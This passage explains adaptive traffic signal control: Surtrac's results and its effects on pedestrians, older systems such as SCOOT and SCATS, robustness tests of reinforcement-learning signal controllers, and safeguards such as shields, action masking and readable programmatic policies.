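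Some drivers lost time. Eleven of the 12 routes improved at midday, but only eight did in each of the other periods. Three of the four routes that got worse in the morning ran along Penn Circle, and Smith and colleagues suggest that the old plan had favoured that road. Surtrac had in effect taken green time from drivers on Penn Circle and given it to others. That may well have been fairer, but it resulted from the instruction to minimise total delay, and no official had to decide that Penn Circle should lose its advantage.

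### Later results, side streets and pedestrians

The same team tested nine more junctions. *Real-Time Traffic Control for Urban Environments* (Barlow, Smith and colleagues, 2014) reported gains close to those of the first test. Stevanovic, a traffic researcher at Florida Atlantic University, told Smart Cities Dive that the approach needed testing on at least half a dozen more sites with different conditions, such as longer blocks and faster vehicles.

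A later trial in Peterborough, Ontario, tested Surtrac on a different type of site, a busy main road 1.75 kilometres long. It was better designed than the East Liberty trial because it alternated between switching Surtrac on and off, so changes in season or equipment could not explain the difference. According to *Reducing Congestion and Optimizing Signal Timing Systems With Miovision Solutions*, eastbound travel time fell by about 11 percent. Miovision, which now owns Surtrac and is reporting on a product it sells, also says that vehicle delay fell by 41.3 percent and that greens ending before the queue had cleared fell by 46.4 percent.

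An average for a main road can leave out longer waits on the streets that cross it. The Florida Department of Transportation evaluated adaptive signals other than Surtrac on several of the state's roads. Travel time fell by about 9 percent on average and queues on the main streets by 16 percent, but queues on the side streets grew by 17 percent. About as many vehicles got through from the side streets as before. On one road in Gainesville, traffic got worse and the system was taken out. Surtrac counts side-street cars in its total, which protects them somewhat, but a few cars can still have to wait repeatedly while a long platoon passes.

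The clearest evidence of harm from Surtrac itself came from pedestrians. Popular Science's *The future of open city streets could start with smarter traffic lights* reports that pedestrians and cyclists in Pittsburgh noticed longer waits while cars idled less, and links this to cameras trained on vehicles. According to Mobility Lab, pedestrians complained early on of interminable waits, and the operators responded quickly. Neither account gives measured waiting times, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but such complaints would be expected with a system that counted only vehicles.

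Carnegie Mellon University later redesigned how Surtrac coordinates with the walk signals. In an April 2020 update, the university's *Surtrac 2.0* predicted that the share of time showing Walk would rise by 20 to 70 percent, depending on the junction. This would help people who arrive while the signal is on or shortly before, but would not necessarily shorten the wait for someone who has just missed it.

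Pittsburgh also protects pedestrians in a cruder way. Thompson-Graves (2022), in *City of Pittsburgh*, a presentation on the city's signal project, notes that most of its signals use pedestrian recall, which gives a Walk signal in every cycle whether or not anyone has pressed a button. This keeps pedestrians from being skipped, but drivers sometimes have to wait when nobody is crossing. The project was testing cameras that could cancel a request after the pedestrian had crossed another way, or extend a phase for someone still in the road. Seattle had a similar dispute over its adaptive signals. The Urbanist reports that the city's transport department was willing to stop signals from skipping the walk phase and to include pedestrian delay in future evaluations.

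### Two older systems, SCOOT and SCATS

Adaptive signals existed long before Surtrac. SCOOT, developed in Britain, and SCATS, developed in Sydney, both adjust cycle lengths, splits and offsets within limits that engineers set. SCOOT uses a central computer to model the queues and makes frequent changes, usually of a few seconds. In SCATS, a regional computer sets the timings for groups of junctions, and each local controller can end a green early if the traffic runs out.

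Changing timings in small steps limits the damage from one bad calculation, because the new timings stay close to the last ones. Surtrac can replace its whole schedule a second after making it, so it depends more on minimum and maximum green times to limit that damage. Its advantage is that a failed computer affects only one junction and, for a while, the forecasts sent to its neighbours. Smith and colleagues argue that central control responds more slowly to local changes and creates a single point of failure.

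It is less clear that the extra freedom moves more traffic. On an 8.2-mile road near Atlanta, travel time fell by 22 percent and vehicle delay by 40 percent at peak periods after the road got SCATS, new detection and bus priority, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *After presence detection, adaptive signal control, and transit signal priority were implemented* (2011). Those figures are close to East Liberty's. The roads and their earlier timings were too different for a fair comparison, but the Pittsburgh results alone don't justify choosing Surtrac over an older system.

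### What people supervise

A person could not realistically approve each of Surtrac's decisions. When a green is about to end, Surtrac may have less than half a second to decide whether to extend it. It sometimes decides too late, so its designers gave it default phase lengths. A person would also need to check the forecasts from neighbouring junctions, and the cars would have moved by then.

Before Surtrac, timers and detectors were already ending greens in East Liberty without anyone's approval, so the project replaced one automatic rule with a more complicated one.

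People adjust the settings and monitor the results instead. The web interface described in *Surtrac 2.0* lets the city's public works staff change minimum and maximum phase times, watch traffic at each junction and review green times and delays over recent cycles. It also alerts them when a camera or another part fails. Before the new version took control of a junction, it ran there in shadow mode, calculating schedules without affecting the lights. Engineers at Rapid Flow Technologies, the company Smith founded to sell Surtrac, read the logs and made adjustments before switching it on.

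However, staff can only correct problems that appear in the records. A display of vehicle delay would have shown the early system doing well even as pedestrians waited longer, and only complaints from the street revealed the problem. An agency that lets a system act and then report needs to decide in advance whose waiting times the reports will include.

It also needs to know who is responsible for acting on them. Iteris' *CMU Surtrac Signal System*, an entry in a regional plan, lists an agreement for Carnegie Mellon to operate Surtrac on some of the city's signals. A resident with a complaint about a crossing might reasonably call the city, but the people who could change the software worked for a university or a company.

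### Surtrac in 2025 and 2026

By 2018 Surtrac had spread to 50 junctions in Pittsburgh, and Rapid Flow had installed it in Atlanta, in Portland, Maine, and in two places in Massachusetts, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Surtrac for the People* (2018). Miovision, a Canadian traffic technology company, bought Rapid Flow in October 2022, according to its chief executive's announcement, *Welcome, Rapid Flow* (McBride, 2022). Adding the system is fairly cheap. It cost Peterborough 46,000 to 50,000 Canadian dollars per junction, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *The Cost to Install a Smart Signal System* (2025).

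Surtrac has spread through Pittsburgh much more slowly than planned. Route Fifty's *Signals Along 'Smart Spines' Optimize Traffic Flow* (2022) described a plan to use Surtrac's technology at nearly 150 junctions on eight main routes. Five months later, Thompson-Graves still listed the adaptive system among the things the city had yet to buy. Pittsburgh Union Progress' *Pittsburgh's long-awaited high-tech traffic management center should open* (2024) reported that in May 2024 the city expected to have two routes and a centre where staff would watch cameras at more than 200 junctions ready within two years. The city had spent years piecing together state and federal grants to pay for them.

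The city was seeking a builder for the centre in 2025, according to a ConstructConnect listing (2025). The Federal Highway Administration's *2025 Program Report* (2026), with information up to March 2025, still describes the adaptive signals as something Pittsburgh will deploy. It is unclear whether the new routes will use Surtrac or a competitor's system, and how many of the original 50 junctions still run Surtrac.

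Miovision now also sells tools that give software less authority. It released Mateo in April 2026 to find junctions that need new timings, and has added Signal Optimizer, which automates parts of retiming but leaves engineers in control.

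## Controllers trained in simulation and tested under changed conditions

Engineers can follow Surtrac's scheduling procedure step by step, but not the policy of a learned controller, which is a large set of numbers that a training program has adjusted. A road agency therefore has to judge a learned controller mainly by test results. Most of these results come from simulators and apply only to the conditions that the researchers simulated, so a controller that cuts delay by a quarter in a simulator may still not be ready to set greens on its own.

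### Observation, action and reward

A reinforcement-learning controller has an observation (the data it receives), a set of actions it can take, and a reward, which is a number that scores the result. Kwesiga, Guin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control*, defined them as follows for a four-way junction much like the one described earlier:

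- The observation is the number of vehicles in each lane and how long each current green has lasted.
- The action is the choice of which two compatible phases to show next, out of eight possible pairs.
- The reward is the total delay of all approaching vehicles, with each delay divided by 300 seconds and the sum made negative.

If three cars have lost 20, 30 and 40 seconds, the reward is −0.3. A fourth car that has lost 90 seconds lowers it to −0.6. The software prevents the controller from choosing any action that would cut short a minimum green or a clearance interval.

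Choosing the best immediate reward would be short-sighted, because a green that helps now may leave a long queue for later. Chen, Fang and Sadeh (2022), in *The Real Deal*, a review of the obstacles to using these controllers on real streets, give the standard formula for the value of an action:

Q(s, a) = average of [r + γ × Q(s′, a′)]

Here s is the junction's current state, a the action, r the reward that follows, s′ the next state and a′ the best action in s′. The discount γ sets how much later rewards count. Suppose holding the green gives a reward of −0.3 now and leads to a state worth −2.0, while switching gives −0.5 and leads to a state worth −1.5. With γ at 0.99, holding is worth −2.28 and switching about −1.99, so the controller should switch.

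At first the controller chooses almost at random. The simulator moves the traffic, and the training program makes the controller more likely to repeat actions that led to better rewards. Kwesiga and colleagues trained their controller for 5,000 simulated hours, about seven months of continuous traffic, although the results had stopped improving well before the end. Researchers train in simulators because no city would allow months of random experiments on its streets.

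Studies differ in what they reward the controller for. In an earlier survey that Chen and colleagues cite, 30 percent of the studies based the reward on queue lengths, 13 percent on vehicle delay and 9 percent on waiting time. The choice affects who gets a green light, because a reward based on queue length counts a driver who has waited three minutes the same as one who has just stopped. All three measures count only vehicles, as Surtrac's did in 2012.

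### Max-pressure control

A learned controller should have to beat a good conventional rule, not just a timer. Max-pressure control, which Varaiya (2013) analysed in *Max pressure control of a network of signalized intersections*, is a demanding test because it needs no training and uses only the queues on the roads that meet at the junction. At each decision it calculates a pressure for every phase and shows the phase with the highest one:

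Pressure = sum, over the movements in the phase, of c × (x − r₁y₁ − r₂y₂ − …)

For each movement, x is the number of cars waiting and c is the rate at which they can cross the stop line. Each y is the length of a queue at the far end of the road those cars are about to enter, and the matching r is the share of drivers who will join that queue. The rule therefore favours long queues that have room ahead of them.

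Suppose cars cross the stop line at 0.5 per second in every movement. Of the eastbound drivers on the main street, 80 percent will go straight at the next junction and 20 percent will turn left. At that junction, 10 cars are already waiting to go straight and 5 to turn left.

| Movement | Waiting here | Average queue ahead | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main street, eastbound | 12 | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 = 9 | 3 |
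| Main street, westbound | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Side street, northbound | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Side street, southbound | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The main street's pressure is 0.5 × (3 + 2), or 2.5, and the side street's is 0.5 × (4 + 4), or 4. The side street gets the green, even though twice as many cars are waiting on the main street, because most of the eastbound cars would only join another queue. If the eastbound queues at the next junction cleared, the main street's pressure would rise to 7 and it would get the green instead.

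Varaiya proved that if any method of control can keep the queues in a network from growing without limit, max-pressure can too, without knowing the demand in advance. The proof assumes that average demand stays constant, that the controller knows the queues and turning shares, that each turning movement has its own queue, and that roads have unlimited room for waiting cars. The last assumption fails quickly in a city. An average block in East Liberty holds about 15 cars per lane before the queue blocks the junction behind. The basic rule also ignores clearance time. At a junction that needs five seconds of clearance, a controller that switched every ten seconds would lose half its time.

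The proof shows that the average queue stays limited, but it doesn't limit any one driver's wait. A single car on the side street adds only 0.5 to that street's pressure, so it may wait a long time while the main street's queue keeps refilling.

### Traffic patterns outside the training data

The most likely change in conditions is a different traffic pattern. Kwesiga and colleagues trained one controller on a single pattern and another on three. They compared both with a detector-driven controller whose timings they optimised separately for each test. This is a harder comparison than the usual one with a fixed timer.

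The two learned controllers cut average delay by 11 to 32 percent, depending on the movement, on the traffic pattern that both had trained on. On the least similar pattern, the controller trained on one pattern did worse than the detectors for eastbound traffic turning left and going straight. The other controller beat the detectors on most movements but did slightly worse on two left turns that only 60 vehicles an hour used.

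Kwesiga and colleagues attribute this to the reward, which adds up delay over the whole junction. Making each of those 60 drivers wait 20 seconds longer adds 1,200 seconds of delay an hour, but saving three seconds for each of 600 other drivers removes 1,800. They describe the second controller as consistently better than the detectors, which is fair for most of the traffic but not for the drivers making those two turns. The study covered one imaginary junction with no right turns and assumed the vehicle counts were correct.

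The patterns that will cause trouble can also be hard to predict. Pei, Borger and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Intelligent Traffic Control*, trained a controller on a simulated grid of nine junctions, with distances taken from central Athens and equal traffic entering from every side. They then tested it on seven invented traffic patterns and one taken from drone recordings of Athens. The average number of vehicles queuing was between 60 and 77 on the invented patterns and 105 on the Athens pattern, although the recorded traffic was fairly balanced and several of the invented patterns were deliberately lopsided.

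Pei and colleagues then trained a second program to mix the eight patterns in whatever way caused the most waiting, and retrained the controller on those mixtures. The average queue on the Athens pattern fell to 33 vehicles. On its worst pattern, the retrained controller had an average queue of 51, about half the earlier maximum. On a ninth pattern, which neither version had trained on, the queue fell from 66 to 38. Pei and colleagues did not give another controller the same amount of extra training on an ordinary mix of the patterns, so it is unclear how much the search for hard cases added. But both studies suggest that varied training helps with unfamiliar traffic.

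### Sim2Signal's 33 changed conditions

A simulator can get more than traffic patterns wrong. In *Sim2Signal*, Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) tested the other kinds of error separately. They trained controllers in one simulator, CityFlow, and ran them in another, SUMO, which stood in for the real street. They first adjusted the two simulators until the same controller produced average travel times within 19 seconds of each other, so that they could attribute any larger difference to the change they then made.

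Al Rafi and colleagues tested two learned controllers on ten road networks with between 1 and 16 signals, based on Tempe and Bullhead City in Arizona, Cologne and Ingolstadt in Germany, and Hangzhou in China. One controller is a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates the value Q of each phase. The other, PressLight, learns from a reward based on max-pressure. They tested both under 33 changed conditions, first without any remedy and then with whichever of 18 published or newly built remedies suited the problem. This took 3,760 runs.

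| Mismatch | What differs from training | Conditions | Effect without a remedy | Effect of remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | Vehicle counts are noisy, detectors are dead or cover only a short stretch of road, or all of these at once | 16 | Moderate on the whole, with short detector range the worst single fault | Helped on average, but made some cases worse |
| Action, delayed | The chosen phase starts 20 to 60 seconds late | 4 | The largest typical increase in travel time | Removed most of the increase |
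| Action, restricted | Rules forbid some changes of phase | 5 | Among the smallest increases | Helped reliably |
| Transition | Drivers accelerate and brake differently because of heavier loads, rain or snow | 4 | Moderate | Helped on average, but not reliably |
| Reward | The city's objective differs from the one used in training | 4 | Always worse than a controller trained on the city's objective | One of three helped |

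Delay reduces performance so much because the controller chooses each phase in response to queues that may have cleared by the time the phase starts. It decides every 10 seconds, so with a 60-second delay, six decisions are always waiting to take effect. Such delays occur at signals that show drivers a countdown, because the controller cannot change the lights until the countdown ends.

The successful remedies predicted what the traffic would be when the phase began and had the controller act on the prediction. They worked well even though they assumed a 20-second delay and the actual delay was up to three times as long. Training the controller with the delay but without a prediction recovered much less of the lost performance. A very poor test result is therefore not always a reason to reject a controller, because if the cause is a known delay, engineers can probably correct for it.

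The restricted-action tests applied the phase rules of real American signal plans, and some of the conditions ruled out about 43 percent of phase changes. When the controller requested a forbidden change, the signals stayed as they were. Remedies worked better when a shield replaced each forbidden request with the controller's next choice.

### When a remedy makes things worse

The remedies for bad sensor data were much less dependable. One of the most common is randomised training, in which the simulator varies the faults or driving conditions between training runs so that the controller learns to cope with many of them. The table gives average travel times in seconds at three single junctions for the DQN controller, a fixed timer and max-pressure.

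| Junction and change | DQN in training | DQN after the change | DQN with randomised training | Fixed timer | Max-pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bullhead City, noisy counts | 118 | 1,448 | 135 | 183 | 130 |
| Bullhead City, detectors that reach 100 metres | 118 | 2,333 | 139 | 183 | 123 |
| Ingolstadt, noisy counts | 30 | 43 | 85 | 54 | 49 |
| Tempe, each detector with a 50% chance of being dead | 143 | 155 | 485 | 198 | 401 |
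| Tempe, snow | 143 | 1,179 | 244 | 221 | 307 |

Randomised training fixed the controller's poor performance in Bullhead City. In Ingolstadt, the same amount of noise had barely increased travel time without randomised training, but travel time doubled with it. In Tempe, randomised training turned a small loss from failed detectors into a large one. An agency could not tell from the Bullhead City result whether randomised training would help at its own junction. The results without randomised training come from single runs, so repeating the training could change the exact figures, but differences this large are unlikely to disappear.

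The 100-metre detector range in the second row is longer than typical. According to Al Rafi and colleagues, cameras typically detect vehicles up to about 60 metres away and loops in the road up to about 35. The DQN trained with vehicle counts for the whole road. When it had counts for only the last 100 metres, 81 vehicles got through the junction in an hour, compared with 1,369 after randomised training. A controller can therefore fail badly because its designers assumed better sensors than most junctions have.

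This suggests that letting a controller choose the next phase is riskier than it first appears. One green that ends too early does little harm, but a learned controller that misreads a certain kind of data will repeat the mistake every time that data appears, and queues will grow until someone intervenes. Only the phase-rule tests enforced a maximum green, so the collapses in the table show what can happen without that limit.

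The tests also left out a common fault. Al Rafi and colleagues modelled a broken detector as one that never registers a vehicle. They cite a seven-month study of 2,263 motorway detectors in which a quarter did fail this way, reporting no data at all. But according to FHWA, detectors at signals more often fail by registering a vehicle all the time. A controller that tolerates the first fault might still give far too much green time to a lane that always appears full.

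### Comparison with the simpler rules

When test conditions matched those in training, the DQN's travel times were 23 to 59 percent shorter than the fixed timer's across all ten networks. The timer was a weak baseline because it gave every phase 30 seconds regardless of traffic. But it used no sensor data, so faulty sensors could not affect it.

Max-pressure was a stronger baseline. At the lowest noise level tested, it produced shorter travel times than the DQN without any remedy on six of the ten networks. With the best remedy for each network, the DQN beat max-pressure on eight, but an agency would have to know in advance which remedy to choose.

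Max-pressure treats a road as empty when the road's detector is dead. On the three-junction network in Cologne, when each detector had a 5 percent chance of being dead, travel time was 1,257 seconds with max-pressure, 144 with the untreated DQN and 169 with the fixed timer. A junction with unreliable detectors may therefore need the timer as a fallback, whichever controller normally runs it.

Neither learned controller was consistently the safer choice. With noisy counts at the single junction in Bullhead City, travel time was 138 seconds under PressLight and 1,448 under the DQN. On the city's three-junction network, at the lowest noise level, it was 2,208 seconds under PressLight and 246 under the DQN. The largest losses tended to occur on congested networks, where an agency has the most to gain from better control.

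### Objectives that differ from the city's

A controller can work as its designers intended and still serve the city poorly. To test this, Al Rafi and colleagues trained controllers on the usual traffic measures and then scored them on four other objectives. One gave new weights to familiar measures of delay, and the others emphasised emissions, safety and fairness. As a benchmark, they trained another controller directly on each objective. The controllers trained on the usual measures did worse than the benchmark on every network.

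The researchers built three remedies, and only one improved the results. It estimated the city's priorities from the scores of several trial controllers and then retrained the controller in simulation. It could not do worse than the original controller, because it kept that controller as an option. With either of the other two remedies, the controller performed worse than with none.

Fairness was difficult to define. The benchmark counts the vehicles that have left each approach where others are still waiting, and its unfairness score is the largest difference between those counts. If one street has sent 200 cars through and another 120, the score is 80. If the junction is gridlocked from the start, and only three cars get through from one street and two from the other, the score is 1, which looks almost perfectly fair. The first version of the objective rewarded gridlock for this reason,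 and Al Rafi and colleagues corrected it by adding a penalty for waiting. They found the flaw in a simulator, where it delayed no real traffic, but a city that relied on the score alone could have mistaken gridlock on a real street for success.

The safety objective is also narrower than its name suggests. It counts a conflict when a vehicle would hit the one ahead within 1.5 seconds if neither changed speed. For example, it counts a car 10 metres behind another and travelling 8 metres per second faster, which would hit it in 1.25 seconds. The measure leaves out collisions between crossing vehicles, and it leaves out pedestrians because the benchmark has none.

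The benchmark is therefore better at exposing weaknesses than at proving that a controller is ready. A controller that fails when one simulator replaces another has a problem that its designers need to fix. But the tests include no real drivers and no pedestrians, and apart from the combined sensor faults, they introduce only one kind of mismatch at a time.

### From the simulator to the street

In 2022 Chen and colleagues wrote that, as far as they knew, nobody had used a reinforcement-learning controller to run real traffic signals. They named four obstacles: unreliable detection, unreliable communication between junctions, the difficulty of showing that a controller complies with the rules, and the variety of road users.

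*Towards Real-World Deployment of Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control* (Müller, Rangras and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulation of one junction in Lemgo, Germany, and a plan to install the controller trained in it at the real junction. A roadside computer would convert sensor readings into the form of data used in training. The trained controller would choose the next phase, and a separate program in the ordinary signal controller would handle the change and enforce the safety rules. Surtrac divides authority in much the same way in Pittsburgh.

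The junction's existing sensors could not supply all the data, so the plan required extra cameras or radar. The same mismatch between the data a controller needs and the data it gets did a lot of harm in the simulated Bullhead City, but Müller and colleagues identified it before their controller had any authority. An agency with a smaller budget could instead train a controller that needs less data, which is also sound as long as the training uses the same limited data.

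Some learned controllers may have been used on real streets since then. *MDRC* (2026), a paper on protecting signal control from corrupted sensor data, cites a 2025 paper whose title describes a system called FuzzyLight as working "in real cities". An agency could learn things from field results that it cannot learn from simulators, but besides the average improvement, it would need to know how long each group of road users waited, what the system replaced, and what happened when a sensor failed.

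### Evidence needed before granting authority

Before letting a learned controller set greens and report afterwards, an agency should test it with the faults its own equipment produces. Maintenance records will show how often detectors fail and whether they usually stick on or off. The tests should include each of these faults, realistic delays, bad weather, and traffic patterns absent from the training data, such as those caused by a closed road or a large event. Some tests should combine several of these conditions, since a snowstorm can slow drivers and cover a camera at the same time.

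The results should include the worst case as well as the average, and list every movement separately. Suppose a controller cuts travel time from 200 seconds to 150 on 99 days out of 100, but on the remaining day a fault raises it to 2,300. The average, 171.5 seconds, is still better than before, but few cities would accept that one day. The controller may be acceptable if engineers can reliably detect the fault and switch to a fixed timing plan.

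A trial in shadow mode, like the one Surtrac's developers used, would test the controller with real sensor data at no risk to traffic. Engineers could see whether its choices became erratic when a detector failed, but not how queues would have developed under those choices, because the ordinary controller would still be running the lights. The next step would have to be a limited trial at a few junctions, with maximum green times enforced and a backup timing plan ready to take over.

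Passing tests under changed conditions would not show that a controller has the right objective. The city has to choose the objective before training starts, and the tests have to measure everything in it. If the city cares how long pedestrians wait to cross, the simulator has to include pedestrians and the score has to include their waiting time. Otherwise, a controller could pass every test while making pedestrians wait longer.

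## Shields that block unsafe choices by a learned controller

A learned controller will eventually meet conditions that nobody simulated, however many tests it passes, so an agency also needs limits that apply while the controller is running. One such limit is a shield, which is software that blocks any choice that would break a stated rule now or make a later breach unavoidable. A shield can enforce rules about a whole sequence of phases, whereas a maximum green covers only one phase at a time.

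### Working backwards from a breach

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, describe how to build one. The designer supplies the rule and a simplified model of the surroundings, and a program does the rest:

1. It lists every state in the model. For a junction, a state might consist of the time, the current phase and the movements that have already had a green.
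2. It marks every state that breaks the rule.
3. It also marks any state in which every available action could lead to a marked state, and repeats this step until it finds no more.
4. The finished shield permits only actions that are certain to lead to an unmarked state.

Suppose two side movements must each start their own green within 120 seconds of the main street turning green. Clearance takes 5 seconds, the figure Pei and colleagues used in their simulated grid, and each green must last at least 10 seconds. The controller has kept the main street green and served neither side movement.

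| Switch begins | First side movement turns green | Its minimum green ends | Second side movement turns green | Within 120 seconds? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second 100 | 105 | 115 | 120 | Yes |
| Second 101 | 106 | 116 | 121 | No |

At second 101 nobody has waited too long yet, but no sequence of phases can now serve both movements in time. The shield therefore forces a switch at second 100. The controller may still choose which movement goes first, but at second 115 the shield forces the change to the other one. With n movements unserved, the deadline is:

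Latest start = 120 − 5n − 10(n − 1)

This gives second 115 for one movement, second 100 for two and second 85 for three. If the controller serves both side movements earlier, the shield does not intervene.

Many learned controllers already have a simpler safeguard called action masking. Kwesiga and colleagues used it to enforce their timing rules by giving a very low score to any choice the rules forbade at that moment. A mask like this would let the main street's green continue at second 101, because that breaks no rule yet.

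The junction example involves only a clock. When the surroundings are uncertain, the shield must assume the worst that the model allows. Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate this with a 100-litre water tank whose valve, once opened, must stay open for three seconds. In the worst case, two litres a second flow in and none flows out, so the shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. The calculation covered 602 states, and the program built the shield in less than a second.

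### Before or after the controller's choice

A shield can give the controller a list of permitted actions, or it can check the controller's choice and replace it if it is unsafe. The second arrangement suits an agency that buys a finished controller, because the agency doesn't need to retrain the controller or know how it works. If the controller ranks its options, the shield can replace an unsafe choice with the highest-ranked safe one.

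Alshiekh and colleagues proved that their shields block an action only if it could lead to a broken rule in some situation consistent with the model. They also tested shields on small simulated tasks, none of which involved traffic signals. A simulated car learning to drive round a block never crashed with a shield, but was still crashing at the end of training without one. In a submarine video game, the shield prevented breaches of two rules about surfacing and did not change the score.

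*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar result from a grid containing lava. The unshielded program reached a reasonable reward but kept breaking the safety rule throughout training. A traffic light controller with good average travel times could likewise keep leaving a few drivers waiting far too long.

A controller trained behind a shield may never learn to avoid forbidden choices, since the shield always replaces them. An agency therefore can't treat the shield as a training aid and remove it once the controller performs well.

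### Weighing interference against delay

The 120-second rule has a definite breach, but a queue of nine cars is only somewhat worse than a queue of six. For such cases Avni, Bloem and colleagues (2019), in *Run-time optimization for learned controllers through quantitative games*, designed quantitative shields, which minimise a combined cost:

Cost = λ × interference + (1 − λ) × imbalance

Interference is 1 when the shield changes the controller's choice and 0 otherwise. Imbalance is the difference between the numbers of cars waiting north–south and east–west. The designer sets λ between 0 and 1, higher for a controller that deserves more trust. A program then finds the shield that would have the lowest long-run average cost if the controller made the worst possible choices.

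Suppose five cars are waiting on the north approach, four on the south, one on the east and none on the west, and the controller gives east–west the green. If one car leaves each queue that has a green, and no others arrive, the imbalance rises from 8 to 9. Giving north–south the green would reduce it to 6, an improvement of 3. With λ at 0.4, the improvement counts for 0.6 × 3 = 1.8, which is more than the interference penalty of 0.4, so the shield overrides the controller. With λ at 0.8, the improvement counts for 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, which is less than the penalty of 0.8, so the controller's choice stands. The full calculation also counts the effects on later steps.

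Avni and colleagues tested the shields in the traffic simulator SUMO, mostly on road networks with two signals. One neural network controlled both signals, and each signal had its own copy of the shield. They judged the results by the total time cars spent waiting.

| Test | Result with the shield |
|---|---|
| Traffic like that in training | The shield intervened well under 10% of the time for most values of λ. Waiting fell at λ = 0.4 but rose when λ was very low. |
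| Rush-hour traffic, absent from training | Waiting fell for most values of λ below 0.7. |
| Six controllers, each trained on a different traffic mix | The gap between the best and worst controllers narrowed. |
| A controller that left the main road on red indefinitely | Twenty changes to its choices kept traffic moving. |
| Priority for buses | Buses waited less when λ was low, at the expense of other traffic. |

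The controller that got stuck is the most persuasive case for a shield. It ran well for roughly half the simulation, so a shorter test would have missed the fault. But at very low λ, the shield overrode the controller too often, and traffic suffered. The shield was the simpler and less well-informed of the two programs, a table of 2,592 entries that took up about 60 kilobytes, compared with about 3 megabytes for the controller.

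A quantitative shield also guarantees less than the 120-second rule. One car on a side street changes the imbalance by only one, so that car could still wait a long time. Avni and colleagues note that their shields are optimal for the simplified model, but that this does not guarantee any level of performance on actual roads.

Part of that gap comes from traffic that changes after the designer has built the model. *Adaptive Shielding under Uncertainty* (2020) addresses this by monitoring traffic density and updating the shield's model while the shield is running. In one of its simulations, the unshielded controller did well for 500 seconds, until traffic shifted towards one direction. Another simulation covered six shielded junctions in Helsinki. Updating keeps the model closer to the actual traffic, but the shield in use is then no longer exactly the one an engineer approved, so the agency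 would also need to approve limits on the updates.

### Masking in the Sim2Signal tests

The Sim2Signal tests give some evidence on masking under real American phase rules. Al Rafi and colleagues tested three remedies with and without a mask, on four road networks under five sets of rules. The remedies were randomised training and two versions of grounded action transformation, which adjusts the simulator to behave more like the place where the controller will run.

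All three did better with the mask. Masked randomised training recovered the most, with one of the masked grounding methods close behind. If a controller scores three phases at −2.0, −2.2 and −3.1 and the rules forbid the best one, a mask makes it choose the phase at −2.2, whereas refusing its request could leave the signals on the phase at −3.1.

The gain could only be small, because the phase rules had added relatively little travel time. Al Rafi and colleagues also never tested a mask on the original controller without another remedy, so the results don't show how much masking would achieve alone. Their mask checked only which phase changes were legal at that moment, so the tests are not evidence about shields that look ahead.

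### Replacing the neural network with a readable program

A shield leaves the neural network in place. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Programmatic Policies from Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Controllers*, replaced it with a short formula that scores each phase:

Score = f(traffic) + bias

The signals show the phase with the highest score. All junctions share the function f, and each junction has its own bias for each phase.

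A large language model searches for f by proposing formulas based on recordings of the neural controller's decisions. Automatic checks reject formulas that don't run, could fail on extreme numbers or violate basic traffic principles, such as that more waiting cars should not lower a phase's score. A second program adjusts the biases to match the neural controller's choices. The formulas that do best on both this match and travel time become the starting point for the next round.

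Xie and colleagues tested the method in simulation on seven road networks with five traffic patterns each. The table gives the results for programs fitted separately to each of the 35 combinations.

| Neural controller | Same choice as the neural controller | Average change in travel time | Cases where the program was no slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoLight | 71% | 12% shorter | 17 of 35 |
| FRAP | 63% | 12% shorter | 24 of 35 |
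| MPLight | 73% | 0.5% shorter | 21 of 35 |
| TinyLight | 64% | 8% longer | 21 of 35 |
| EcoLight, which can only hold or move to the next phase | 84% | 18% longer | 15 of 35 |
| EcoLight, with a program free to choose any phase | 48% | 23% shorter | 30 of 35 |

The program that most closely matched a neural controller produced the worst travel times, because with only two options, small errors in switching accumulated. The last row is not an equal comparison, since the program had more freedom than EcoLight. Even so, a program that agrees with a neural network on about two-thirds of choices is a poor explanation of that network. An agency that wants readable rules should install the program itself.

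In 946 of 1,050 transfers to other road networks and traffic patterns, the programs derived from MPLight were also no slower than MPLight. But MPLight often performs badly on unfamiliar networks, so matching or beating it there doesn't prove that a program controls traffic well. The programs are small. One derived from MPLight needs an average of 28 bytes to store its numbers and about 62 arithmetic operations per decision.

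At one junction in Hangzhou, the formula gives higher scores to phases with high pressure, the measure used in max-pressure control, and adds a small bonus for keeping the current phase. Its average travel time was 84 seconds, compared with 86 for MPLight and 104 for max-pressure. Two of the four phases have a bias of 0.42 and one has −0.34. An engineer can see that this last phase starts 0.76 points behind those two, so a single car waiting for it might never get a green. The automatic checks would not detect this possible problem, because they examine f before the program sets the biases. A shield with a maximum wait would ensure that the car gets a green.

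### Safeguards based on uncertainty

A controller could also account for how reliable its forecasts are. *Safe Urban Traffic Control via Uncertainty-Aware Conformal Prediction and World-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Chandra, Navneet and colleagues, 2026) attaches a range to each traffic forecast, based on the size of past errors. If 90 percent of past errors were no more than 1.5 times the stated uncertainty, a forecast of 20 vehicles with an uncertainty of 4 becomes a range of 14 to 26.

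The controller runs 16 junctions and receives the forecasts, their uncertainty and warnings of unusual traffic. Five learned models predict the effect of each action, and the spread of their predictions indicates how far to trust them. An action counts as safe if the models predict it will bring traffic sufficiently closer to an uncongested state.

Chandra and colleagues report a safety rate of 95.2 percent, compared with 69 percent for PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method. They also report a higher reward. "Safety" here means keeping congestion within three limits: an average queue of at most 50 vehicles, a longest wait of at most 120 seconds and a flow of at least 80 percent of the baseline.

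All three limits apply to expected values. If the longest wait was 90 seconds in nine periods and 300 seconds in the tenth, the average would be 111 seconds, which is within the limit even though someone waited five minutes. The shield in the worked example would have prevented that wait. Uncertainty estimates can make a controller more cautious when its information is poor, but they don't replace a fixed limit on what happens to each road user.

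### When the guarantee fails

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield prevents every breach as long as the surroundings behave as the model allows. If the surroundings behave differently, the proof no longer applies.

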